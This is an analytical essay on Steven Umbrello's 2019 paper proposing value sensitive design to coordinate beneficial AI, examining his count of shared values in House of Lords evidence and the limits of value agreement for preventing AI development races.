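# Steven Umbrello's 2019 proposal to coordinate beneficial AI through value sensitive design

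## Value sensitive design and the problem of coordinating AI developers

*Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach* is a paper by the ethicist Steven Umbrello, then at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in Turin. It appeared in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on 6 January 2019. Umbrello asks how companies, governments and the public, who often want different things from artificial intelligence, could work together on AI that benefits society. He proposes value sensitive design (VSD), a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. He thinks VSD can identify values that these groups already share and help designers build them into AI systems early on. His evidence comes from submissions to a House of Lords committee on AI. To his knowledge, nobody had yet examined VSD as a means of coordination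 over AI.

The proposal draws on two literatures. One developed around software design and examines what designers owe to the people their products affect. The other comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that competing developers will take too few precautions.

### Designing with values in view

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began VSD in the early 1990s within human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as what "a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples range from clean air to morning tea. Because the definition is so broad, in practice the method concentrates on values with moral weight. They list thirteen of these as prompts for designers, including privacy, autonomy, freedom from bias and accountability,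 and warn that the list is incomplete.

Whether designers should start from a list at all is disputed. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) note that a ready-made list can leave out something that matters in the case at hand. Asking stakeholders can also fail, because people can't always put an important value into words and designers may not have asked everyone they needed to. Evidence to a parliamentary committee is open to both of these problems with asking stakeholders.

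The method starts from the premise that technologies are not neutral. Friedman and colleagues hold that a device's design and social forces together shape what it does, and that neither determines it alone. An office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account and hard for them to keep anything private. But how people use it still depends on their goals, just as some people use a screwdriver to dig up weeds.

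Friedman and colleagues also hold that certain values are universal, though cultures express them differently. Inuit living in an igloo, for example, have conventions that protect privacy without separate rooms. Describing a value more abstractly also makes it look more universal. They present this as an empirical claim based on work in psychology and anthropology. It matters for Umbrello's project because a ministry and a software company may both endorse transparency and still disagree about whether anyone should publish source code.

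Stakeholders are the people whose values count, whether they use a system or its output (direct stakeholders) or only feel its effects (indirect stakeholders). Medical records software shows why designers need both categories. Its makers have often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients, who don't use the software but whose privacy depends on it. Because the indirect group can grow to include all of humanity, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. AI is so widespread that this rule still leaves a great many people to consult.

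### Cookies and consent: one case through the three investigations

Value sensitive design consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat and combine as a project goes on. One early test case was the cookie, a small file that a website stores through a visitor's browser, often to recognise that visitor later. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected personal information did so without telling users or asking for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users said they wanted sites to ask for consent.

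A conceptual investigation identifies the stakeholders, the values at stake and what those values mean. Here the central value was informed consent, which Friedman's team broke into five criteria, drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects. Consent is informed if the user receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms (disclosure) and understands it (comprehension). It counts as consent if nobody coerces the user (voluntariness), the user is capable of deciding (competence), and there is a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later (agreement).

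A technical investigation examines the technology. The team used the five criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years, beginning in 1995. The browsers had improved by showing users more about cookies and giving them more options for refusing them. But in 1999, as in 1995, the default was to accept every cookie, and neither browser explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. A technical investigation can also involve building something, and the team went on to modify Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Their version listed cookies in a sidebar as websites set them, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

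An empirical investigation studies the people who use a system or are affected by it. The team's evaluations during development led it to add a sixth criterion for informed consent, minimal distraction. Users who face many requests over trivial matters may stop paying attention before an important one arrives, or may find the requests so annoying that they accept or refuse automatically, as when people dismiss a consent banner unread. The team thus used what it learned from users to revise its conceptual account of informed consent. Friedman and colleagues call the method iterative because of this kind of feedback.

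### When the values conflict

Asking people for consent conflicts with leaving them in peace, but a better interface could partly achieve both. Sometimes no available design can reconcile conflicting values. The economist Timur Kuran called this situation moral overload, and *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) brought the idea into engineering ethics.

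Kuran's definition begins with the set X of options open to an agent. Each value the agent holds sets a minimum, so that an option x is acceptable only if the degree to which it realises value i, written vᵢ(x), reaches a threshold tᵢ. The options that pass every test make up the moral opportunity set:

M = { x ∈ X : vᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for every value i }

Moral overload is the case in which M is empty. Suppose a city must decide whether to put security cameras in all its public places. It will fail on privacy if it installs them and on security if it doesn't. The city can pick the lesser failure, but the obligation it did not meet remains as what philosophers call moral residue.

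Van den Hoven and colleagues prefer to enlarge X, the set of options. A camera system that restricts the flow of personal data, for example, adds an option that may clear both thresholds. They admit that inventions can also make new values relevant. Nuclear power may cut greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves radioactive waste to later generations, whose interests must then be considered too. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, trace many moral conflicts to bad decisions in the recent past, such as cuts to healthcare budgets that made hard choices more likely once the pandemic came. This supports looking for conflicts early, as VSD is meant to do.

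Umbrello uses "moral overload" a little differently from Kuran, whose definition has one agent holding all the values. Umbrello applies it to several stakeholders who bring conflicting but important values to the same design. This makes the problem harder, because a single agent can decide which of its own minimums to relax, but when a company, a regulator and a patients' group each bring their own, somebody has to decide whose minimum gives way. VSD can reveal such a conflict before anyone builds the system, but it is much less clear that VSD can resolve it. Umbrello lists the difficulty of resolving moral overload in a principled way among the method's limitations.

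### Getting developers to choose beneficial designs

Umbrello takes the phrase "beneficial AI" from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who used it as shorthand for AI designed to be safe and beneficial for society. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) distinguishes the technical challenge of working out what safe and beneficial designs look like from the social challenge of getting developers to use them. He thought the social challenge was pressing because the field was then focused on building more capable systems, with little regard for their social impacts.

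Baum divides the remedies by where the motive comes from. Extrinsic measures act on AI researchers from outside, through constraints, such as a law forbidding certain designs, or incentives that make some designs more attractive. These measures generally rest on the assumption that researchers would otherwise choose differently, so they need ways to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures are meant to make researchers want beneficial AI. For instance, a research community can cultivate a norm in favour of it or stigmatise harmful work. He also recommends choosing messengers whom researchers respect and framing the message in terms that appeal to them.

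Baum's main claim is that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones, partly because people's attitudes can decide whether a rule works. Most dog owners obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Many people believe that a ban on burning the American flag might provoke more burning in protest. Both examples are analogies. There was little research on promoting beneficial AI, so Baum borrowed from better-studied areas such as environmental protection.

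VSD could enter this scheme on either side. A government might require companies to use it, or a team might adopt it because its members care about the people their product affects. It best suits the willing team, because it gives designers ways to act on a concern for values but explains less about where that concern comes from. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that values may conflict with economic objectives and power, but they argue that VSD can still help by producing alternatives. If a standards committee is about to adopt a protocol that threatens privacy, and a VSD analysis yields another that protects privacy and keeps the other properties the committee needs, citizens and advocacy groups can better answer the claim that there was no reasonable alternative. This seems right, but a better argument helps only where somebody with power over the decision has reason to listen.

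### The special issue on superintelligence

Umbrello's paper appeared in the special issue *Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*. Its editors were Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute. Superintelligence here means AI significantly more intelligent and capable than humans. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, the book that reprints the issue's ten papers, Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) write that people working on AI safety had begun to study how the relevant actors might coordinate, as well as the technical problem of building safe systems.

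The preface gives three reasons for the shift, the first of which the editors call "multiplier effects". Making AI safe is a hard technical problem that will take time to solve, and coordination could let developers slow down when necessary instead of racing. In a race, a company that pauses for another month of tests may lose its lead to one that does not, so even a cautious developer feels pressure to skimp on safety. Relieving that pressure would help every technical approach.

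On pragmatism, the editors point out that coordination is an old problem. Many of the actors who matter are already known, and researchers can learn from existing work and past high-stakes cases. The editors claim only that this is a reason to expect useful research. The third reason is urgency. They saw race dynamics slowly emerging among major powers and thought there was still time to shape relations between present and future developers.

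Yampolskiy and Duettmann wanted the collection to map the field so that researchers would not duplicate or unwittingly undermine one another's efforts. They also hoped that some of the lessons would apply to other existential risks, such as those from biotechnology. The coordination topics in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*'s call for papers, *Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*, included AI race scenarios, the game theory of coordination, ways of rewarding and penalising actors, and acceptable surveillance for safety. The call also included stakeholder engagement and near-term routes into AI policy, and Umbrello's paper fits most easily under these two topics.

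### Two meanings of coordination

Most of that list describes strategic coordination, in which competing developers adjust their conduct together, for example by agreeing to avoid a race. Umbrello seeks agreement on design values, in which different groups accept a common set of values to guide the design of AI. Either can exist without the other. Two companies might both rank safety and transparency first among their principles and still rush to market because each fears the other will release first. Two hostile states might agree to limit a weapon while sharing few values, because each prefers mutual restraint to an arms race.

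Umbrello's choice of subject widens the distance between the two. Although he was writing for an issue on superintelligence, and had co-written a chapter on VSD and intelligent agents with De Bellis in 2018, he sets aside "any in-depth discussion of superintelligence or AI risk scenarios". He wants arguments that can immediately affect existing and near-future AI systems. He assumes this immediacy is valuable because writers on AI risk had expressed urgency. For Yampolskiy and Duettmann, however, the urgency came from an emerging race between major powers, and a hospital deciding how much of its diagnostic software's reasoning to explain to patients may not be in a race with anyone.

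## How the paper extracts shared values from parliamentary evidence

To find values that different groups already share, Umbrello read what companies, academics, charities and public bodies had told the House of Lords committee, and counted how many documents supported each of twelve values. One contributor may write that AI should be transparent, while another wants companies to open their source code. To count both as support for the same value, he used the values hierarchy, which the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013.

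### The values hierarchy

In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) describes three levels. Values, at the top, are the most general descriptions of what is good or desirable. Norms spell out what respecting or pursuing a value means in a particular context, and design requirements are specific enough for an engineer to work from. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, uses the example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

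Moving down the hierarchy is called specification, because each step makes the level above it more specific. Moving up means asking why somebody wants a requirement. A person who read the 450-centimetre rule in a regulation could ask what it was for and arrive at living space, then at animal welfare. Neither direction is deductive. The idea of welfare doesn't imply the number 450, and a farmer might give hens more room only because they lay better.

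Designers also have to decide what they mean by a value before they can specify it. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control over one's own information, the app needs an interface where users decide what to share and can change their minds. Privacy can also mean that information goes only where people would find it appropriate, for instance to their doctor but not to their employer.

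Umbrello places values at the top level and calls them objective, meaning that they do not vary with context or culture, whereas norms do. He cites his own earlier work as arguing against this view. The assumption lets him treat different demands from a police force and a charity as expressions of one value.

Umbrello has two reasons for reading the hierarchy in both directions. Starting from values suits a technology not yet built, but AI systems were already in wide use, so he thought a method that only looks ahead would come too late. The contributors also had different backgrounds, some in philosophy and others in engineering, and he needed a way to compare a principle with a technical recommendation. Van de Poel's hierarchy already allowed the upward reading, although Umbrello presents it as a departure from how the founders of VSD saw the process. His contribution in 2019 was to apply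 it to a large body of political evidence. He and van de Poel later used norms to connect values and requirements in both directions too.

### The committee and its evidence

The House of Lords set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to examine how progress in AI would affect the economy and society, and what ethical questions it raised. According to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee issued a call for evidence that July and received 223 written submissions. Between October and December it heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. The contributors included Google, DeepMind, Amnesty International, Thames Valley Police, the governments of China and Japan, and many individual academics.

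Umbrello chose this inquiry because it had a definite beginning and end, and because its media attention and potential influence made material easy to find. These are good practical reasons, but they don't suggest that the contributors' views are typical. He sorted the contributors into four groups by the affiliations stated in the documents.

He also describes the contributors as experts whom the committee appointed to draw up reports, which is wrong for those who submitted written evidence. The call was public, and the committee wanted to hear from "as many people and organisations as possible". Anyone could submit up to six sides of A4 within seven weeks. Those who did presumably had either a strong interest in AI policy or staff to write about it.

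The wording of the call also matters. One of its eleven questions suggested that contributors might discuss privacy, consent, safety and diversity, and another asked when a lack of transparency in AI systems was acceptable. Nobody had to answer every question, but some contributors must have written about transparency because the committee asked about it. The call did not mention control, which makes the large number of documents Umbrello found in support of it more striking.

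### Reading the evidence in both directions

Transparency, which many contributors named explicitly, is Umbrello's main example of the downward reading. The corresponding norm is that users and designers should be able to understand how and why a system reaches its decisions. A common technical recommendation was to give them access to the source code. Umbrello rightly points out that this is not enough, since the code alone does not show why a system made one decision rather than another or what data it used. He suggests the stronger requirement that a system continually explain its logic and inputs. For a bank's lending software, that could mean telling rejected applicants which facts about them counted and how.

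For the upward reading, Umbrello takes the recommendation that developers determine how diverse and inclusive their data sets are. Suppose a company checks whether the photographs it uses to train a face recognition system show people of all ages and skin colours, so that the system will work for everybody. The value behind the check is inclusivity. Umbrello says that contributors never put forward diversity or inclusivity as values in their own right, and that he inferred both from requirements. But he also says that such checks strengthen transparency, because they show what goes into a system. A single recommendation can therefore lead up to two or more values, and he gives no rule for deciding how many to count.

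The value behind each of the committee's recommendations depends on the answer to "for the sake of what?". The members wanted the government to encourage new ways of auditing data sets, so that AI would not "inadvertently prejudice the treatment of particular groups". The value here is fairness, or freedom from bias. Friedman and colleagues list freedom from bias as a value, but neither term is among Umbrello's twelve values. In the sentence about auditing, the committee also asked for more diversity in the training and recruitment of AI specialists. That request concerns who builds the systems, so counting every call for diversity would mix recommendations about people with recommendations about data.

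Individual contributions raise similar difficulties. Umbrello quotes Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, who argued that any law requiring transparency should specify whether the explanation must come before a system is used or may come from testing it afterwards. Umbrello does not say which values he recorded for Reed. Transparency is an obvious choice because Reed uses the word, but another reader might add accountability, since testing a system afterwards under the same circumstances also helps to establish who was at fault for a failure. Reed gave both written and oral evidence, as did 23 of the 57 witnesses, and it is unclear whether Umbrello counted such people once or twice.

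### Twelve values in four groups

The main result of *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach* is a table showing how many documents in each group supported each value. Umbrello counted a document if it explicitly supported the value or contained a norm or requirement from which he could infer the value. Here are his figures in descending order, with row totals in the last column.

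| Value | Academics and universities | NGOs, think tanks and non-profits | Governmental bodies | Industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 62 | 27 | 13 | 44 | 146 |
| Control | 65 | 35 | 7 | 34 | 141 |
| Security | 44 | 33 | 9 | 35 | 121 |
| Consent | 35 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 84 |
| Accountability | 35 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 80 |
| Responsibility | 41 | 15 | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| Diversity | 26 | 14 | 5 | 24 | 69 |
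| Efficiency | 19 | 16 | 5 | 19 | 59 |
| Data privacy | 9 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 33 |
| Inclusivity | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Accessibility | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

Every group gives some support to every value, which is the overlap Umbrello was looking for. But the groups rank the values differently. Academics and NGOs mention control more often than transparency, while government and industry mention transparency more often. Among NGOs, transparency comes third, behind control and security. Accountability ranks second among governmental bodies but eighth among NGOs, which mention consent two and a half times as often as accountability.

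Some of these gaps are small. Only three documents separate control from transparency among academics, and a second reader could easily reverse that order. The paper also omits the total number of documents in each group. Thirteen governmental documents supported transparency, but without knowing whether the total was 15 or 30, readers can't tell whether governmental bodies favored it more than companies did.

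The number of documents that mention a value is also a rough guide to what people care about most, because a submission that mentions efficiency in passing counts as much as one devoted entirely to it. Van de Poel distinguishes disagreement over whether a value is relevant to a design from disagreement over how important it is compared with others.

### The data privacy discrepancy

Umbrello writes that control came second and data privacy third, but in his table data privacy comes ninth, with 33 documents. His bar chart also puts data privacy third, with segments of 46, 36, 8 and 37, for a total of 127, while the table has 9, 5, 5 and 14. The other eleven bars match the table, so the error affects only data privacy. The PDF has both sets of figures, and the table in the journal's web version has the same data privacy row.

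The larger count for data privacy, 127 documents rather than 33, is probably correct. Umbrello treats transparency, control and privacy as the three most explicit values, and the committee's call mentioned privacy in two questions. A count of 33 would also be odd when 84 documents support consent, since people often ask for consent in order to protect privacy. If 127 is correct, security drops to fourth place and NGOs mention data privacy most, one document ahead of control. The paper does not list which documents supported which value, so readers cannot use it to confirm the count.

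### How the categories affect the ranking

Explainability comes last, with 15 documents, partly because of how Umbrello divided up the values. He reports that most contributors wrote of transparency while others preferred "interpretability" or "explainability", sometimes interchangeably. The committee settled on "intelligibility" and treated technical transparency and explainability as two ways of achieving it. In his discussion, Umbrello makes explainability a requirement that serves transparency, so by his own upward reading, a document that asked for explainability should count towards transparency. The combined total would be between 146 and 161, depending on how many documents he had already counted under both.

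Accountability and responsibility are also close in meaning. Umbrello counts 80 documents that support accountability and 78 that support responsibility. If he had merged the two, the total could have been anywhere from 80, if every document supporting responsibility also supported accountability, to 158, if no document supported both. At the upper end, the merged value would rank above transparency. So even first place in the ranking depends on how he separated the values, which he does not explain.

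Control is even harder to interpret because Umbrello never defines it. It could mean human control over what an AI system does, or people's control over their own data, which the committee discussed at length. On one of van de Poel's accounts, control over one's data is the same thing as privacy. Umbrello took safety, privacy, accountability and sustainability from earlier work as starting points, but safety and sustainability are missing from the final twelve values. He may have put safety under security, but a contributor worried about a surgical robot injuring a patient has a different concern from one worried about hackers stealing medical records.

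This calls for written coding rules that define each value, give examples of what counts, and explain how to handle documents that fit more than one category. The paper has none, and does not mention a second person independently coding a sample of the documents. Without such a check, readers cannot tell how far the numbers reflect the evidence rather than one person's judgement. Van de Poel lists a tool for writing such rules, the "value-oriented coding manual", among the methods available to VSD.

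In his conclusion, Umbrello says he drew the values from reports, testimonies and newspapers, and he contrasts policy reports with news reports. In his methods section, he describes the written and oral evidence but does not mention collecting newspaper articles. He does not name any newspapers or say how many articles he read, and it is unclear whether the articles affected the totals.

### How many documents support two values at once

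The totals do not show how many contributors supported the same combination of values. If a out of N documents support one value and b support another, at least a + b − N must support both. Transparency has 146 supporters and control has 141. If N is 280, counting all the written submissions and oral testimonies, the minimum overlap is seven documents. If N is 223, counting only the written submissions, the minimum is 64. Umbrello says that he read both kinds of evidence but labels the figures as numbers of "unique reports", so N could be either.

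The true overlap is probably well above the minimum. By the table's figures, the average document supports about three values if N is 280 and about four if it is 223, and people who write about the ethics of AI tend to raise several concerns together. But even if N is 223, the totals leave open the possibility that no document supported transparency, control and security together. A table of how often each pair of values occurred in the same document would have shown the actual overlap, and Umbrello must have had the information to make one.

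### What the referees asked

Umbrello submitted the paper on 18 December 2018 and a revised version eleven days later, and the journal accepted it on 2 January. In the published reviews, both referees expressed doubts about the method. One asked whether the 223 submissions and 57 testimonies were a representative sample of the population by age, gender, occupation, educational level and family size. In the final text, Umbrello concedes that they do not represent everyone AI affects, directly or indirectly. He calls the study an initial sketch and leaves a representative sample to later work, repeating the referee's five characteristics almost word for word.

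Those characteristics, such as age and family size, suit a survey of individuals better than a set of documents from organisations such as IBM. It would be more useful to know whose views were missing from the evidence, such as those of job applicants screened out by software. Umbrello suggests that committees could find this out by identifying the values their chosen contributors share, then consulting groups they had overlooked to see whether the values still overlap.

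The same referee objected to the words "if valid" in a sentence about what the findings might achieve, because they expressed uncertainty. Umbrello changed the sentence to say that the findings "have the potential" to help. The original wording was better, given the problems with the count. The referee also asked him to name every source he had used, because one list ended in "newspapers, etc." In response, he removed "etc." from the list but left "newspapers" in.

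One referee asked for a comparison with approaches already used for the same purpose, and the other asked how VSD had outperformed conventional approaches and what the study's hypotheses were. The final text includes no hypotheses and no such comparison, only a general statement that people often choose VSD because it combines conceptual work with empirical and technical analysis.

For each value, Umbrello could have separately counted the documents that named it explicitly and those where he inferred it from a norm or requirement. The second count would show how much the upward reading adds to an ordinary search for words like "transparency". For diversity and inclusivity, the second count would equal the total, since he says he inferred every instance. For transparency, the two counts can't be worked out, because his conclusion says the value always emerged from the downward reading, while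 his discussion refers to documents that raised it "either explicitly or as a design requirement".

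## Whether shared values lead to coordination

Umbrello wants to show that VSD can turn an overlap in values into coordination, so even a perfect count would take him only part of the way. The argument of *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach* runs roughly like this:

1. Technologies carry values, whether or not their designers intend it.
2. What stakeholders say about a technology reveals their values, even when they talk only about technical details.
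3. Groups with different interests share some of these values.
4. Designers can turn the shared values into design requirements.
5. So VSD offers a framework for coordinating the groups.

VSD starts from the premise that technologies carry values, and Umbrello uses his count as evidence that groups reveal and share values. He offers much less support for the move from values to requirements. He admits that VSD has no clear way to embed values in a design, which is why he borrows van de Poel's hierarchy, and that his study leaves out technical investigations. A study he cites as a precedent had trouble with the same step. Dignum and colleagues inferred a set of basic values from what the Dutch government, companies and NGOs wrote about shale gas. But the government abandoned the plan to extract the gas, and Mouter, de Geest and Doorn later argued that this left Dignum's team no way to find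 out what the groups would have wanted from an actual design.

Umbrello says in the abstract that the study has shown that value sensitive design (VSD) provides a framework for coordination, but elsewhere he allows that a list of common values may be only "a starting point for collaborative actions". He claims that VSD helps people find common values and makes conflicts between values visible so that designers can address them, and that it therefore lets people intervene both before and after deployment. He wants a committee to work out design requirements once it has checked that overlooked groups share the values it found. All of this would help a committee or company that already wants to act on the results.

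### One word, different demands

People agree more easily that privacy and justice matter than on what they are, as van de Poel pointed out in a lecture described by the Delft Design for Values Institute (2018). AI policy documents often name the same values. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, a study of how designers identify values, cites a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena that found 11 shared values, including transparency, across 84 such documents. VSD therefore adds something only if it helps people agree on what these values require.

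Two supporters of transparency can want very different things, as Chris Reed's evidence to the Lords committee shows. He distinguished ex ante transparency, where an explanation is available before use, from ex post transparency, where the explanation comes from testing afterwards.

Suppose a patients' group and a hospital both tell a committee that software for reading chest scans must be transparent. The patients' group wants ex ante transparency, meaning that doctors should not use the software until its makers can say which features of a scan lead to which diagnosis. That may limit the makers to a fairly simple model. The hospital wants only ex post transparency, so it would accept a large neural network whose reasoning nobody can explain, as long as the makers keep every scan and a copy of every version so that an investigator can rerun the case after a misdiagnosis. If the hospital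 also insists on accuracy that only the neural network can provide, no available design will satisfy both. Umbrello's table would record both groups' documents as favouring transparency, without showing this conflict.

A weakness of reading the values hierarchy upwards, from requirements to the values behind them, is that it removes the details over which groups disagree. Some of the overlap between groups' values may therefore come from the method itself.

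Umbrello reports that contributors thought it difficult or impossible to make systems transparent after the fact, and he himself recommends building in explainability from the start. But he thinks some limits on ex ante transparency could be justified, because requiring it in full might severely curtail innovation. He writes that contributors "universally" accepted that loss of innovation where fundamental human rights were at stake. By his own table, however, at least a third of the documents did not support transparency, so "universally" can only describe the contributors who discussed the matter. His advice may well be good, but contributors who preferred ex post testing have not agreed to it.

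A defender of VSD could answer that working down the hierarchy would expose the disagreement, because the patients and the hospital would have to write down what they meant. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven consider clarifying concepts in this way crucial when designers derive requirements from values. It may also show that some demands are compatible. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* puts transparency at the top of a hierarchy, with explainability, traceability and record keeping among the ways to achieve it. One hospital system could give patients a plain explanation and auditors a full record. But the groups have to do this work together, and they have little chance to do so if they send separate written submissions to a committee.

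### When designers have to choose between values

Groups that agree on what each value means may still find that they can't satisfy them all at once. *Explainable AI in radiology* notes that more complex AI systems tend to be harder to interpret, which creates a tension between accuracy and explainability. Storing every scan so that investigators can rerun a case puts patients' privacy at risk. Umbrello says VSD can help establish how much of one value stakeholders would give up for another. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't resolve the moral overload that he lists among VSD's limitations.

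Combining several values into one ranking is harder than it looks. Suppose the hospital compares three designs on three values:

| Design | Transparency | Privacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist using the scan and the patient's full medical history | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Statistical model using the scan alone | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Neural network using the scan and the past year's records | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

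The hospital cannot choose a design by preferring whichever one does better on more values. By that rule, the checklist beats the statistical model, the statistical model beats the neural network, and the neural network beats the checklist.

A cleverer rule won't remove the problem altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved an impossibility theorem about combining the preferences of individuals, and van de Poel applies it to values in a chapter of the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Handbook of Ethics, Values and Technological Design*. Take at least two values and three designs, and suppose the designer knows only how each value orders the designs. Then no rule can always produce a complete and consistent overall ranking and also meet four modest conditions:

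- It works whatever the orderings are.
- If every value favours one design over another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two designs doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value dictates the result.

Arrow's theorem rules out a general procedure of this kind, but a designer may still find a good answer in a particular case. *The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design* reports that engineers also disagree about how far the theorem applies to their work. Umbrello's proposal faces the difficulty twice, first when a designer combines several values and again when a committee combines the rankings of several groups. The second case is closer to Arrow's original problem. Van de Poel simplifies the problem by assuming a single designer who takes a moral point of view.

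Van de Poel discusses six ways of dealing with value conflict. Three of them avoid Arrow's result by assuming that designers can compare performance on different values. In cost-benefit analysis, designers express every value in money. In direct trade-offs, they set an exchange rate between values, such as how many additional correct diagnoses would justify keeping another year of records. Under maximin, they choose the design whose lowest score is highest. People may lack the information these methods need, or may refuse to make the comparisons, such as how much money would justify betraying a friend.

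The other three methods need no common scale, but they may not identify one best design. Satisficing means setting minimums, as Kuran does, and may leave the hospital with several acceptable designs or none. Innovation means trying to create a better option. Judgement means reconsidering what the conflicting values are and what they require.

Refrigerator manufacturers, for example, had to use judgement when a ban on CFCs in the 1990s forced them to find a new coolant. They first took safety to mean that the coolant should not burn, which ruled out coolants with much less effect on the climate. Greenpeace then persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification institute approved the refrigerator as safe. The industry came to define safety as a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, and other European manufacturers switched to coolants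 such as propane.

This is closer to what Umbrello hopes for than anything in the committee's evidence, because a campaign group, a company and a certifier agreed on a workable requirement. That also depended on a company being willing to build what was required.

### Missing stakeholders and universal values

A requirement that satisfies everyone who wrote to the committee may still be bad for people who didn't. Umbrello wants committees to consult more groups, and he also wants designers to think through the relevant values themselves, since stakeholders may overlook how things like infrastructure and technical standards shape a technology. This is sensible when designers can't reach everyone affected. But it also lets them speak for people who haven't agreed to anything, so it can improve a design without coordinating anyone.

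*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports a related objection to VSD in general. Manders-Huits, and Reijers and Gordijn, argue that VSD cannot distinguish moral values from stakeholders' mere preferences. Umbrello's count is open to this objection because a company that wants efficient software to save money and a charity that wants it to shorten waiting lists would count equally as support for efficiency.

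Friedman and Hendry answer that VSD is open to any ethical theory, and that the people involved in a project decide what makes a value moral. That may be enough for a team with a common outlook, but a ministry, a company and a charity would first need to agree on how to decide that.

Ethical theory can help designers notice more issues, though. For *Eliciting Values*, 71 young trainee IT professionals examined three products using utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology. Each theory led them to notice different issues, and they identified both values specific to the products and broader ethical principles. But they still concentrated on mainstream values and on individuals, and neglected social and environmental issues. So careful reflection by designers seems an unlikely substitute for consulting the people a committee has missed.

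Umbrello is also unsure whether the values are universal. In his conclusion, he lists the assumption of universal values among VSD's limitations and describes his case study as socially and culturally situated. He and van de Poel later wrote that social, cultural and political norms affect how people understand values. In *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design* (2022), Umbrello defends value pluralism, which he distinguishes from relativism. He argues that designers should consider and refine different sets of values, and build AI systems that people can modify as the systems cross borders and values change.

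These doubts matter less for agreement within one country than for AI that companies sell around the world. British doctors, patients and regulators, for example, could settle on requirements for hospital software even if no value were universal. Across countries, adaptable design suits a system that explains itself to patients, who may want different things in different places, but not a safety limit that every developer must observe, because a limit that each country can adjust may not restrain anyone. Umbrello also calls pluralism a fundamental part of Western liberal democracies, which gives other governments no obvious reason to accept it. He acknowledges that he has not dealt with how to combine plural values into overall public ones.

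### Why developers who value safety may still race

Suppose two AI companies overcome all these difficulties and agree on exactly what a safe system requires. Each must either complete six months of safety tests or release its system early. The available business is worth 10 units. If both companies make the same choice, they get 5 each, but if only one releases early, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Both companies also care about harm to the public, whoever causes it, so each early release lowers both companies' payoffs by 3 units.

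The table gives A's payoff first and B's second:

| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A releases early** | 6, −2 | −1, −1 |

If company B tests, company A gets 5 by testing and 6 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets −2 by testing and −1 by releasing early. A is therefore better off releasing early whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with −1, although each would have gotten 5 if both had tested.

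Both companies care about safety, and they agree about it. Let h be the weight each company gives to the harm from one untested release, measured in units of business. Releasing early brings in 4 extra units, so each company will do it if h is less than 4. But if h is greater than 0, both would be better off if both tested. Shared concern for safety solves the problem by itself only if it outweighs the commercial gain.

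Umbrello did not address this problem in 2019, but his 2022 paper partly answers it. He argues that moral and economic values can strengthen each other, and gives the example of Volvo, which became a leader in car safety after Sweden adopted a zero-tolerance policy on road accidents. In the two-company example, if customers paid more for tested systems, the commercial gain from early release could fall below 3 units, and both companies would then test. But in Umbrello's account, carmakers developed new safety technology to meet strict public requirements, so the Volvo example supports regulation at least as much as voluntary design.

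Umbrello also recommends envisioning cards, which prompt designers to consider, for example, a system's effects on later generations. Many of the exercises take less than three minutes. The cards make it easier to think about safety, but a company that finds a problem still has to decide whether to delay the system's release.

The example also leaves out that companies release one system after another. Each might keep testing as long as its rival did, knowing that otherwise both would go back to racing. For that to work, each would have to know whether the other had tested. Agreed requirements could help, since it is easier to check whether a company has published the results of specified tests than whether it has been "responsible".

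### The September 2026 lawsuit

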